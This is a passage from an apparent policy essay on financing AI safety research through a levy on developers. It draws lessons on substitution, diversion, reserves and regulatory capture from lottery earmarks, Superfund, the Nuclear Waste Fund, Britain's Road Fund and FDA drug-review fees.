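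Lotteries make a good test because some states reserve the profits for schools while others put them into the general fund. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed lottery states over time, including 16 that reserved the profits for primary and secondary schools. Local school districts received 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar, compared with about 30 cents of each dollar of profit in states that used the general fund. The districts spent at least 80 per cent of what they received on schools, which amounts to at least 40 to 56 cents of each earmarked dollar.

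*Does Earmarking Matter?* (Novarro 2002) found a similar gap. A dollar of lottery profits earmarked for education raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar with no earmark, and by 60 cents more than a dollar earmarked for something else. School budgets are far larger than lottery profits, so legislatures could easily have cut other school funding by the same amount, but they evidently did not offset the full amount.

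Jones (2013), in *Education's gambling problem*, was more pessimistic, finding no significant rise in education spending after states dedicated lottery revenue to education. Between 1989 and 2008, 12 states started a lottery for education or switched an existing one to that purpose, and the study compares them with the other states before and after the change. State revenue rose by about 3 per cent and spending outside education by 5.6 per cent. The estimate for education spending has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest increase.

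Jones also found that a lottery raised spending on primary and secondary schools in the earlier years that Evans and Zhang studied. Legislatures may have become better at diverting the money, or the later lotteries may have differed in other ways, since many paid for university scholarships.

Private donations to education charities also fell, by 7 to 8 per cent, after a state introduced an education lottery, while donations to other causes did not. The charities had not cut back their fundraising, so donors seem to have decided that education needed their money less. Some of the states may therefore have ended up with less money for education than before.

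Earmarked money can also add to spending on a broad purpose while replacing funding for something narrower within it. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* summarises a study of lottery earmarks for higher education in all 50 states from 1990 to 2009. State appropriations to higher education rose by about 5 per cent, starting in the second year. Merit scholarships also grew, but need-based grants fell by about 12 per cent. An AI safety fund could likewise raise total spending while a government dropped the kind of research with the fewest supporters.

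### Do earmarks make government bigger?

Crowley and Hoffer (2012), in *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, tested whether governments use popular purposes to raise money for everything else, with data from 49 states in 1988, 1993 and 2005. Of the 15 combinations of tax and purpose, eight had no detectable effect on spending for the intended purpose and two reduced it. Seven of the 15 raised total state spending.

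| Tax and purpose | Change in spending on the purpose | Change in total state spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales tax for education | +$0.23 (could be chance) | +$0.96 |
| Personal income tax for education | +$0.56 | +$0.68 |
| Corporate income tax for education | −$1.83 | +$2.53 |
| Alcohol tax for education | +$15.27 | +$3.64 (could be chance) |
| Vehicle registration for highways | +$0.30 (could be chance) | +$2.03 |

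Some of these figures are implausible as effects of an earmark. No legislature adds $14 of its own to every dollar of alcohol tax, so the states that reserve alcohol taxes for schools probably differ from the rest in other ways. The highway results also changed with the method. Crowley and Hoffer found no detectable effect of earmarked fuel taxes on highway spending until they accounted separately for fuel taxes that states had not earmarked. They then estimated that each earmarked dollar raised highway spending by about $1.20.

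Each dollar of sales tax raised total spending by 96 cents, which is not unusual, because states generally spend what they collect. In the same calculations, a dollar of a state's other revenue raised total spending by about 85 cents. It is more informative that 73 cents of each sales tax dollar went to purposes other than education. However, Evans and Zhang's evidence on lotteries follows states over many more years, so it gives a better idea of how much earmarked money usually stays with its intended purpose.

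### How little tobacco money went to preventing smoking

In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states an estimated $200 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits about the cost of treating smokers. *Tobacco Settlement* (Shames, 2007), GAO's testimony to the US Senate, notes that the settlement put no restrictions on how states could spend the money, though many people had expected a good part of it to go to preventing smoking. From fiscal 2000 to 2005, states allocated 30 per cent to health care, 22.9 per cent to budget shortfalls and 3.5 per cent to tobacco control.

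The share has hardly changed. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, states will spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit in fiscal 2026. That is 3.4 per cent of the $21.7 billion they will collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and 22 per cent of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. The campaign wants higher tobacco taxes and more money for prevention, and its $21.7 billion total includes taxes that nobody had promised to spend on prevention.

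These shares do not measure how much the money added to total spending. If a state spends 3 per cent of its money on its first anti-smoking programme, all of that is new spending, but a state that spends half may add nothing if the money only replaces what it already spent. Inman cites an estimate by the economist Monica Singhal that each settlement dollar raised spending on tobacco control by 20 cents, compared with almost nothing for an extra dollar of residents' income. That is hard to reconcile with an average share of 3.5 per cent, although the effect of an extra dollar can differ from the average. By either figure, most of the money went elsewhere. A large settlement over an AI accident could easily have the same result unless the agreement reserved some of the money for safety.

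### Small budgets and visible programmes

A levy can replace only money that the legislature would otherwise have spent, so it adds most where that amount is small. If the budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have stayed at $10 million, a $100 million levy for the centre could replace at most $10 million in appropriations. But if Congress would otherwise have provided the $100 million a year that Trahan and Obernolte proposed, the levy could replace all of it. The relevant budget is therefore the one Congress would have passed without the levy, which may be much larger than today's.

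Giving the fund separate programmes that outsiders can follow should also help. Inman describes a case in Uganda, where the central government sent money to local schools but only 15 cents of each dollar arrived at first, because district officials kept the rest. The government then publicised the amounts and gave village councils the power to monitor the spending, and the share rose to 85 cents. This was closer to diversion than to substitution, but the remedy applies to both, because people who know what a programme should receive can complain when it receives less.

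Publicity can also reduce private donations. Jones found that donations to education fell further in states that seemed to advertise their lotteries more, judging by their administrative costs. For each extra cent per dollar of ticket sales that a state spent on administration, donations fell by about another 1 per cent. The fall also appeared larger where voters had approved the lottery directly. A well-known AI safety levy might discourage Congress from using the money to replace existing spending, but also persuade philanthropists that their money was no longer needed. The fund could reduce this risk by publicising the work it does not pay for as prominently as the work it does.

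### Writing a rule against cuts

Legislatures often try to prevent substitution by forbidding it. Washington, D.C., expects more than $100 million from settlements with companies that made or distributed opioids, and its law requires that this money "shall supplement, and not supplant" other funding. KFF Health News' *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* reported in 2026 that the city's next budget nevertheless uses $2.3 million of it for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, and at least $5.5 million more for treatment centres that the general budget used to fund.

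The chair of the city's advisory commission is confident that the city would have paid for these things anyway. The health department replies that the council approved the budget and that the spending fights addiction. Both points may be true, but they don't answer the objection. Thirteen states have similar bans for opioid money, and KFF Health News found that oversight and enforcement were lax.

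A ban on supplanting requires showing what a government would have spent without the new money. A maintenance-of-effort rule avoids this by setting a minimum level of spending in dollars. The United States has used one since 1996 for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a federal grant that gives states $16.5 billion a year to help poor families. To receive its full share, a state must spend at least 80 per cent of what it spent in 1994 on the programmes that TANF replaced, as GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2024) explains.

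A rule that the money must add to total spending needs a base year, a percentage, a list of spending that counts and a penalty. States also have to send the federal government an annual report describing each programme they count, though the government does not publish these reports.

Inflation has reduced the real value of the minimum. A state that spent $100 million in 1994 must still spend $80 million, because Congress has never adjusted the amounts for rising prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant*. Prices have more than doubled since 1994, so $80 million now buys less than $40 million did then, and the state can comply even after cutting its real spending by more than half.

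This weakness was familiar before TANF existed. Education Week (1987) described a lottery study that called such rules for schools "usually ineffective", because inflation pushes spending up each year whether or not the earmark adds anything. Linking the minimum to prices would solve only part of the problem. In the table of AI safety spending, a rule that held Congress to the previous year's $50 million, even with a small increase for inflation, would have missed nearly all of the $30 million that Congress withdrew.

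### How states met the minimum without spending more

States have also widened what they count. *What Rules Apply to a State's Maintenance of Effort?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed a state to count charities' cash donations and the value of goods and services they provided, as long as it could verify the spending and had an agreement with the charity. Three states reported counting such contributions in 2007 and 13 in 2011, according to GAO. GAO later found that 16 did so by 2015, including one that worked with a food bank to count the value of the food it gave out. According to a notice for a 2012 U.S. House hearing, some states also reported volunteers' hours as spending, valued at an estimated wage.

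A state that does this can withdraw its own money and still meet the minimum. If it has to spend $80 million and charities already spend $20 million on similar work, it can sign agreements with them and cut its own spending to $60 million without helping anyone new.

States had another reason to report as much spending as possible. Federal law sets a target for the share of families on assistance who take part in work activities, and states that spend more than their minimum get credit towards it. In fiscal 2009, 16 of the 45 states that met the target would have missed it without the credit, according to GAO. The federal government proposed in the Federal Register (2023) to stop counting contributions from private third parties.

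An AI levy would allow a version of this trick if a government could count developers' own safety work towards its minimum, because it could then satisfy the rule with research that the companies were going to do anyway. A sound rule would count only appropriations to a fixed list of programmes, exclude money from the levy, and use as its base the average of several years before anyone proposed the levy. If the base were a single year that officials knew about in advance, they could cut spending in that year and keep the lower minimum permanently.

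Penalties are harder to design. The federal government can withhold money from a state that breaks the TANF rule, but no higher government can withhold money from Congress. Congress could instead suspend the levy whenever its spending fell below the minimum, and it has attached conditions of this kind to the fees drug companies pay for product reviews. But suspending an AI levy would give developers a strong incentive to lobby for spending cuts. If the levy raised $100 million and stopped when appropriations fell below $50 million, developers could save $100 million by persuading Congress to cut appropriations from $50 million to $49 million. It would be safer to keep collecting the levy and require Congress to make up any shortfall the following year, although Congress could repeal that requirement too.

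### Why private safety spending is harder to protect

In the figures used here, developers spend four times as much on safety as the government does before the levy. No official budget records the developers' safety work, and companies define it differently. One may include content filters, cybersecurity and routine product tests, while another counts only research on controlling future models.

Companies could change these labels to suit the rules. Suppose developers cut $20 million of real safety research after the levy begins, but relabel $20 million of ordinary reliability testing as safety work. They would report $250 million of in-house spending instead of $230 million. An evaluator who trusted the reports would conclude that P was zero and that the levy had added $70 million, when it had added only $50 million.

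A minimum based on each company's past spending would not protect in-house spending in practice, and it would penalise the developers that had spent the most on safety. A company that spent $100 million before the levy would have to keep spending that much, while a rival that spent nothing would have a minimum of zero. Companies that expected the rule would have good reason to delay safety projects until the base period ended.

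The levy need not reduce private spending. A developer needs its own researchers to understand outside findings and apply them to its models, so better public research could make in-house work more valuable. Developers might then spend more on it, which would make P negative. Jones notes that small British charities that received National Lottery money later attracted more donations. A grant may have reassured donors that a charity was sound. Grants from a respected AI safety fund could likewise help small research groups attract donations, even if the fund discouraged gifts to the field as a whole.

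### Records to collect before the levy starts

An evaluator needs several years of spending records from before the levy, because a single year shows no trend. Developers will start adjusting their spending once they expect a charge, so record collection should begin before a legislature settles the details.

| Record | What it helps to show |
| --- | --- |
| Appropriations for each public safety programme, with official plans for later years | Public money withdrawn |
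| Each developer's safety projects, with staff time, computing and payments to outsiders | In-house work cut or relabelled |
| Grants from philanthropists and companies, by recipient | Donations withdrawn or attracted |
| The same information from similar developers that will not pay the levy | What would have happened anyway |
| Salaries and computing prices | Whether extra money bought extra work |

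Project records are much more useful for this check than company totals. If a developer moves a reliability team into its safety division, its safety total rises, but a list of projects shows that the same people are doing the same job. Auditors could keep the list confidential and publish only the sums. They should apply one definition of safety work throughout, and if the definition has to change, they should report at least one year's spending under both versions.

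In the example, official plans from before the levy show that Congress intended to appropriate $80 million, but it appropriated $50 million, so G is $30 million. In-house safety spending grew by 25 per cent at developers that did not pay the levy. At that rate, the paying developers would have increased their spending from $200 million to $250 million, but they spent $230 million, so P is $20 million. The net addition is therefore $50 million.

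With so few AI developers, the estimate would be rough. If the comparison companies' spending had grown by 15 per cent, P would be zero and the net addition $70 million. If it had grown by 35 per cent, P would be $40 million and the net addition $30 million. The comparison could also be misleading, because developers that do not pay the levy can still read the fund's research and cut their own. Their spending would then grow more slowly than it would have without the levy, and the evaluator would underestimate how much private money the levy had replaced.

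## Matching the fund to the need and keeping it from diversion

A levy that at first brings in new money and adds to total spending can still fail years later. The United States collected billions of dollars to bury waste from its nuclear power stations and has not buried it. Congress let the taxes for cleaning up polluted land lapse while much of it was still polluted. In Britain, chancellors diverted money that motorists had paid for roads.

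### Fees for nuclear waste that nobody has buried

In 1982 Congress made the Department of Energy responsible for disposing of used nuclear fuel and made power companies pay for this in advance. The fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity sold. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time would owe about $7.9 million a year. Silberman (2012), a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, put the total for all reactors at some $750 million a year.

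The law gave the department until 1998 to have a permanent site ready. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the government dropped the project in 2010 and went on charging the fee. The law also required the energy secretary to check every year whether the fee was too high or too low, but according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the department had never proposed a change.

Power companies and state regulators sued, and in 2012 the court ordered the department to do the check properly. The department replied that the fund might end up with anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus. Silberman (2013), in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, called this range "absolutely useless" and ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero to Congress. The National Law Review's *DC Circuit Denies Rehearing Nuclear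 Waste Fee Decision* reports that the secretary did so in January 2014. The fee fell to zero later that year.

The fund has kept growing because it earns interest. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*.

| Nuclear Waste Fund, 1983 to September 2025 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Received from power companies | 21.8 |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | 37.3 |
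| Received for defence waste | 3.8 |
| Spent | 11.5 |
| Balance | 51.4 |

In fiscal 2025 the fund took in almost $2 billion, while the waste programme spent $22 million. Congress has to release the money each year, and it released only $12 million for 2026. The Department of Energy requests the same amount in its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A larger sum would achieve little without a disposal site, and Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* reported in October 2026 that Yucca Mountain had no opening date.

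Most of the spent fuel sits at the power stations, and the government compensates the companies for storing it. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* gives the estimated federal liability in late 2024, which was nearly as much as the whole fund.

The department's latest request would also use the idle balance to cover some costs of new "innovation campuses" for nuclear fuel, as far as the 1982 law allows. *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices*, a commentary in POWER, warns that the government could go further and spend the fund on recovering plutonium and uranium from used fuel.

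Collecting the fee early made sense because people who use nuclear electricity now should pay for waste that someone will have to bury later. Silberman accepted that a zero fee could push that cost onto future customers. Most of the cost of this year's AI safety research, by contrast, falls this year, so there would be much less reason for a safety fund to hold a balance many times its annual spending.

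### Superfund's missing taxes

In 1980 Congress made companies liable for cleaning up hazardous substances they had released. It also set up a trust fund, usually called Superfund, for sites where nobody liable could pay. Three taxes were financing the fund when they lapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). Refiners and importers paid 9.7 cents a barrel on oil. Chemical companies paid between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, with a matching tax on imports. Corporations in any industry paid 0.12 per cent of a measure of their income above $2 million.

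All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. The programme ran on past receipts until fiscal 2003 and after that mainly on transfers from the general fund. The gap of almost eight years between the taxes expiring and the money running out probably made it easier for Congress to do nothing. The cost then passed from the oil and chemical industries to taxpayers in general. By 2021, 49 sites had construction projects that could not start for lack of money.

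Congress brought back the chemicals tax in July 2022, at twice the old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel. Consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1995, so the chemical rates were worth about the same as before and the oil rate somewhat less. The oil tax now rises with inflation and has no end date, while the chemicals tax expires again in 2031. Congress did not revive the tax on corporate income.

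The restored taxes made about $1.2 billion available in fiscal 2024, less than half of the $2.5 billion officials had forecast, according to E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*. Receipts for fiscal 2025 were higher, at about $1.61 billion, based on the quarterly figures in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*.

Congress had already started to rely on the new money. According to a briefing from the EPA (2025), the environmental agency that runs the programme, the taxes were at first supposed to add to its annual appropriation. But Congress cut that appropriation by $744.5 million in 2024, and the agency used tax receipts to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* shows that Congress cut it by another 47 per cent for 2026, to $282.8 million. A rule against cuts is meant to prevent this kind of substitution, which can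 also leave the programme short of both kinds of money if the forecast is poor.

The agency cleared the backlog of 49 sites in fiscal 2022, when the taxes had barely begun, but the money came from a $3.5 billion transfer out of the general fund.

### Britain's Road Fund

In 1909 David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, taxed cars and petrol and promised to spend all the revenue on roads. "The Exchequer will derive no benefit whatever from it," he told MPs, in a statement that an MP later read to the House (Hansard, 1936). The promise mattered because Austen Chamberlain, speaking for the opposition, had called the petrol tax fair if it paid for roads and said his side would oppose it otherwise. Parliament reorganised the arrangement as the Road Fund in 1920.

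Motoring then grew much faster than planned. The duties of 1920 were meant to yield about £8 million a year. In his 1926 Budget speech, Winston Churchill, then Chancellor, said he expected £20.1 million from them and that the fund had nearly £19 million in reserve (Hansard, 1926). A Treasury minister had argued against a separate fund in a 1923 memo (republished by the Eno Center for Transportation, 2015), and Churchill now acted on that argument.

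He took £7 million of the reserve. He also permanently took a third of the duties on private cars and motorcycles, about £3.5 million in the first year, on the grounds that much motoring was a luxury. But road spending did not fall. According to Hansard, he promised £21 million for roads in the coming year, £3.5 million more than the year before.

In 1927 Churchill took the other £12 million, and an MP called out "Highway robbery", but Churchill's argument was better than the heckle suggests (Churchill, 1927). Two-thirds of the fund's income arrived in the last quarter of the financial year, while it spent money all year round, so it held a large balance to get through to January. A fund that earned and spent £20 million a year in this way would have spent £15 million by the end of December but received less than £7 million, so it would need over £8 million in hand. Churchill offered to lend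 the fund what it needed during the year instead, which would free the cash for other uses with little harm to the roads.

MPs voted 234 to 127 against limiting the transfer to £3 million. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Matters in Parliament* (1927) reports that, by one Liberal MP's count, Churchill had taken £27 million in two years, including the diverted duties. It also reports that Churchill assured critics the fund's independent status had not changed.

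The earmark lasted another nine years. Neville Chamberlain, Austen's half-brother, moved £4.47 million to the Exchequer in 1935 to help pay for tax cuts, according to Hansard (1935). In 1936, with Britain rearming, he took another £5.25 million and ended the earmark. The duties, by then worth £31.5 million a year, would go to the general budget, and Parliament would vote money for roads annually, according to his speech in Hansard. Chamberlain said the road programme would not suffer. One MP asked what that undertaking was worth when the government had broken the original one. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Topics* reports that the question went unanswered. The Road Fund survived in name, on government grants, until 1955.

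Opponents in 1936 blamed the transport minister as much as the Chancellor, arguing that if roads were killing people, there should have been no surplus to take. Supporters replied that there was no reason to expect car taxes to match the need for roads, and that a minister who could ask Parliament for money might get more. Both points seem right to me as history, but the first is more useful to anyone designing a fund.

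Raids like these are common elsewhere. McCleary found that when money was tight, Ghana temporarily froze its road fund, Mali diverted money from its road fund, and Zaire's government and public enterprises stopped paying their fuel bills, which included the fuel tax. The Social Market Foundation notes that Britain first earmarked revenue from its tax on sugary drinks for reducing childhood obesity but later absorbed it into general taxation.

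### Why some earmarks last

Many earmarks outlive the politicians who created them. A possible reason comes from public choice theory, which explains politics by the interests of the people involved. When a tax pays for one group's programme, that group has an interest in defending it. Hardly anyone campaigns to protect the taxes that feed the general fund, because each person has only a small stake in it, while companies lobby hard for exemptions. An earmark should therefore be safest when it takes a little from many people and gives a lot to a few, and most vulnerable when it takes a lot from a few and spreads the benefit widely.

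Superfund is close to the vulnerable kind. The American Chemistry Council's *Why Superfund Chemical Taxes Should Be Repealed* argues that the chemical industry has already paid for the clean-up several times over. In February 2026 senators introduced a bill to end the oil tax (BillTrack50, *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026*, 2026). People who live near polluted sites have more at stake than most, but they are scattered and have no comparable lobby.

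An AI safety levy would have the same weakness, because a handful of developers would pay it and almost everyone would benefit. Its most determined defenders would probably be the researchers who received its grants, and their support could help it survive a hostile government.

That protection becomes a problem when the money stops doing much good. Suppose 40 research groups each receive $2 million a year for a testing method that no longer works on newer models. Moving the $80 million to better research might be worth an extra $80 million to the public, or about 60 cents for each American household. Only the groups, which would each lose $2 million, would have enough at stake to turn up to a hearing on the change.

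Motorists who defended the Road Fund wanted good roads, so they had reason to complain about bad ones. Grant recipients, however, can benefit from research even if it helps nobody else. An AI fund would therefore be better off with defenders who use its results, such as government testers or hospitals choosing a model.

### The account and the power to spend

A trust account keeps a levy's revenue separate and carries unspent money into the next year. Unspent money in an ordinary account often returns to the general budget, which encourages officials to spend it in a hurry. Carrying money over suits research, since a good project may not be ready by the end of the financial year. But calling an American federal fund a "trust" gives it little legal protection, because Congress can still change the law.

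Who can release the money matters more. Spending from the Nuclear Waste Fund requires annual votes by Congress, which releases a tiny fraction of the fund. Superfund's tax receipts have been available without a further vote since fiscal 2023, and Congress responded by cutting the Superfund money it still controlled.

Presidents can hold money back too. Under Lyndon Johnson, the federal government refused to pay states their allocations from the highway trust fund, supposedly to restrain inflation. Commercial Motor's *Old readers start here* (1972) reports that a federal judge in Kansas City ruled it illegal to restrict payments the government had already authorised. Road users said the delayed projects cost far more in the end.

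For AI safety, a legislature could approve three or four years of spending at once, up to a ceiling, and let the fund's managers decide when to spend the money within that period. Researchers could then hire people for a whole project without waiting for each year's budget. The legislature could still refuse to approve more spending at the end of each period.

### Reserves, caps and refunds

A levy on training runs would need a larger reserve than most taxes because its revenue would depend on a few companies. At the 4.8 per cent rate in the earlier example, each large run brings in $20 million, so five runs a year bring in $100 million. If two developers each postponed a run from December to January, the fund would collect $60 million one year and $140 million the next, even though the total number of runs over the two years was unchanged.

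The following example has a fund that starts with $40 million and spends $100 million every year.

| Year | Taxable runs | Revenue ($ million) | Balance at end of year ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 7 | 140 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 140 | 40 |

At the end of the second year, the fund holds enough to cover a full year's spending, and a finance minister could easily call that a surplus. Two years later, the balance is zero. Under a $50 million cap on the balance, the fund would have lost $10 million at the end of the first year and $40 million at the end of the second, leaving it $50 million short over the next two years.

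A cap still makes sense, as long as it allows for swings of this size. McCleary suggests that revenue beyond what a programme can use should go back to the general budget, or at least earn interest until there is a good use for it. Another option is to adjust the levy each year:

next year's levy = planned spending + target reserve − current balance

If the fund plans to spend $100 million and wants $100 million in reserve, the levy must raise $140 million when the balance is $60 million and nothing when it is $200 million. Developers would pay more just after a year in which they trained less, so correcting the balance over two or three years would be easier on them.

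If a surplus goes to the general budget, ministers gain from slow spending, as Churchill did. If it is refunded equally to five developers, each gains 20 cents from every dollar the fund doesn't spend, and some may start to find fault with its grants. Using the surplus to lower future charges creates the same temptation. I doubt any refund rule removes it entirely, so the people who approve grants should not be the people who get the refund.

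A reserve is also safer if the fund has already promised it to someone. In 1927 Philip Snowden, speaking for the opposition, objected that most of the Road Fund's money was for schemes already approved, but Churchill promised to finance them from elsewhere. A signed contract for three years of research would be harder to bypass than an approved plan.

Most of these difficulties shrink if the government sets the budget first and divides the cost among developers, as New York will. The fund then needs enough cash to cover late payments, but not two years of low revenue.

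### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a levy, but the levy can lapse if the legislature doesn't act in time, as Superfund's taxes did in 1995. The legislature should therefore review a five-year AI levy in its third year, to leave time to renew or replace it before the money stops.

When the levy expires, the fund should also stop awarding new grants but keep paying existing ones. If a fund awards $60 million in three-year grants each year and pays them in equal annual instalments, it will still owe $40 million on the newest grants and $20 million on the previous year's when the levy ends. It should therefore set aside $60 million to cover these payments, on top of any reserve for a bad year.

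A duty to review the levy does little unless someone can enforce it. Power companies had the money and the motive to sue over a fee that might be too high, but it is less clear who would sue because an AI levy was too low. Legislators could at least specify what happens if the responsible agency misses its review. For example, the levy might fall to the amount needed to cover existing grants, which would keep a balance from building up while researchers still got paid.

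Amounts fixed in dollars also need regular review and adjustment. For an AI fund, the review should check computing prices and researchers' pay, since general inflation may not track either well.

### When money arrives faster than researchers

A new levy could raise more in its first year than safety researchers can use well. Suppose the levy raises $100 million a year, and researchers can make good use of $60 million in the first year and 30 per cent more each year after that. The unspent balance reaches $62 million after two years, then falls to $29 million after four as the amount researchers can use each year overtakes what the levy raises. If that amount grows by only 10 per cent a year, the balance reaches about $122 million after four years and is still rising.

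Nobody knows which growth rate is more accurate, so it would be safer to start the levy at about $60 million and raise it when good projects go without funding. This also avoids building up a large balance before the fund has done anything to earn public support.

A programme can absorb a sudden inflow of money if the work is ready, as Superfund did with its $3.5 billion. The EPA had committed or spent almost $3.3 billion of it by October 2024, helped by a queue of projects that lacked only money. An AI fund could build its own queue by reviewing more proposals than it can afford and publishing the ones it would fund next. The AI Safety Fund turned away most applicants in its second round, so applicants are not scarce, though the rejections don't show how many had good ideas.

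A fund can buy computing time within weeks, but training a researcher takes years. If AI systems come to do more of the research, the supply of computing may limit progress more than the supply of researchers does, and the fund could then spend a larger levy sooner. Until then, any computing bought beyond what the available researchers can use would sit idle.

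## Deciding who controls the spending

Whoever runs an AI safety fund will need help from the companies that pay for it, because these companies have the models, most of the computing power and many of the best researchers. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee. Payers can gain influence by bargaining over how a regulator spends their money, setting its goals, hiring its staff or threatening to stop paying, and they rarely use bribery.

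A regulator's targets matter because some of its work is much easier to count than the rest. Suppose an office can test 20 models a year for two weeks each, or 10 models for four weeks each. If developers choose the targets, the office will probably run the shorter tests, because developers notice every week they wait and nobody notices a danger that only a longer test would have found.

Regulators may also go easy on companies they hope to work for. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who left the US Food and Drug Administration, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. That doesn't show that any of them had been lenient, and a reviewer might impress a future employer by being strict. But the salaries at AI companies would make it hard for an AI regulator to keep its staff.

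Large companies are unlikely to leave a big market over a fee, but if the fee has an expiry date, they can threaten to withhold support for renewing it.

### How drug companies came to pay for drug reviews

American drug companies have helped pay for reviews of their own products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, had been short of reviewers. Before the Act, reviews took 29 months on average and HIV treatments waited for years, according to an article by Yale researchers summarised in *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025). Under the Act, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to faster decisions.

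In fiscal 2027, the fee for a drug application with clinical data is $4.6 million, and the fee for one without is half that, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay about $417,000 a year for each eligible product already on the market. A company with ten such products and one new application with clinical data would owe about $8.8 million. Small businesses can avoid the application fee on their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt.

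The fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve a drug. A company pays for its application even if the FDA rejects it. An approved drug brings in an annual fee, but the FDA sets a total revenue target by formula and divides most of it among the products on the market. Adding a product therefore mainly lowers the fee on the others.

The FDA has come to depend more on the fees. They covered 7 per cent of the cost of the drug-review programme in fiscal 1993 and 75 per cent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* reports a share of 77 per cent for fiscal 2025, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion.

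Congress tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA can collect and spend them only if a spending law specifies the amount and public funding meets two minimums. Both the agency's general appropriation and the public money it spends on drug reviews must be at least what they were in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2025 the minimum for drug reviews was $287.6 million, and the FDA spent $399.0 million.

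The FDA's minimums for public funding rise with inflation, unlike the minimum for state welfare spending, but they do not limit the share that companies pay. If the FDA had cut its public spending on reviews to the minimum in 2025 and made up the difference with fees, companies would have covered 84 per cent of the cost. Congress could also have cut the agency's general appropriation by more than half without going below the minimum. From fiscal 2021 to 2026, that appropriation rose by about 2 per cent while fee revenue rose by more than 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). An AI fund could limit its dependence on company money more directly with a rule that public money must cover, say, a third of its budget.

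Unlike AI developers paying a research levy, drug companies have little reason to lobby for budget cuts that would suspend their fees, because they would lose the reviewers who approve their products.

### Who negotiates the terms

Congress authorizes the fees for five years at a time, and the current authorization expires on 30 September 2027. BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, points out that the FDA loses its power to collect the fees if Congress does not renew them. At the end of fiscal 2025, the agency had saved enough fee money to last about 11.5 weeks. Lawmakers have often treated renewal as something they must pass, and they have generally made no changes to the terms that the FDA and the industry negotiated.

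The talks on the next renewal took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings. In April 2026, officials gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to FDA minutes of that meeting. The seventh meeting in the series, in May, was scheduled to last half an hour and was used to confirm that the talks with industry had ended (FDA, 2026).

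Public Citizen's *Comments Regarding PDUFA VIII Negotiations* (2025) objects that the negotiating meetings exclude everyone outside the industry. The group wants Congress to pay for reviews and bring the fees as close to zero as possible. The Yale researchers would let representatives of the public join the talks but would keep the fees, because the FDA has lost so many staff that it could not manage without that money.

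The companies did not get everything they might have wanted. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the proposed deadlines for reviewing drug applications are unchanged. According to FDA minutes, industry negotiators pressed for slower fee growth and asked how much fee money the agency had spent on severance pay. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains that the draft would cut the programme's base revenue by about $48.3 million. The draft would also halve the application fee for companies that run at least one early trial in the United States. The FDA must send its final proposal to Congress by 15 January 2027.

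The negotiated terms also affect what the FDA can look for. At first it could spend the fees only on work between a company's application and the agency's decision. Later renewals let it use them to watch for harm from drugs already on sale. An AI levy that paid only for tests before release would have the same gap, and developers might not be eager to close it.

### Faster reviews and approvals at the deadline

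Reviews did get faster, with the average time falling from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. The FDA now aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months, and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* shows that the agency met its deadlines for 27 of 29 standard applications and 38 of 40 priority ones from fiscal 2024.

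In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether review deadlines made approved drugs less safe. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they studied approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and found that many approvals came just before the deadline. Relias Media's *News Briefs* reports that drugs approved in the two months before the deadline later had four to five times the rate of withdrawals or serious safety warnings of drugs approved earlier or after the deadline. The drugs approved in those two months included the painkiller Vioxx, which was withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

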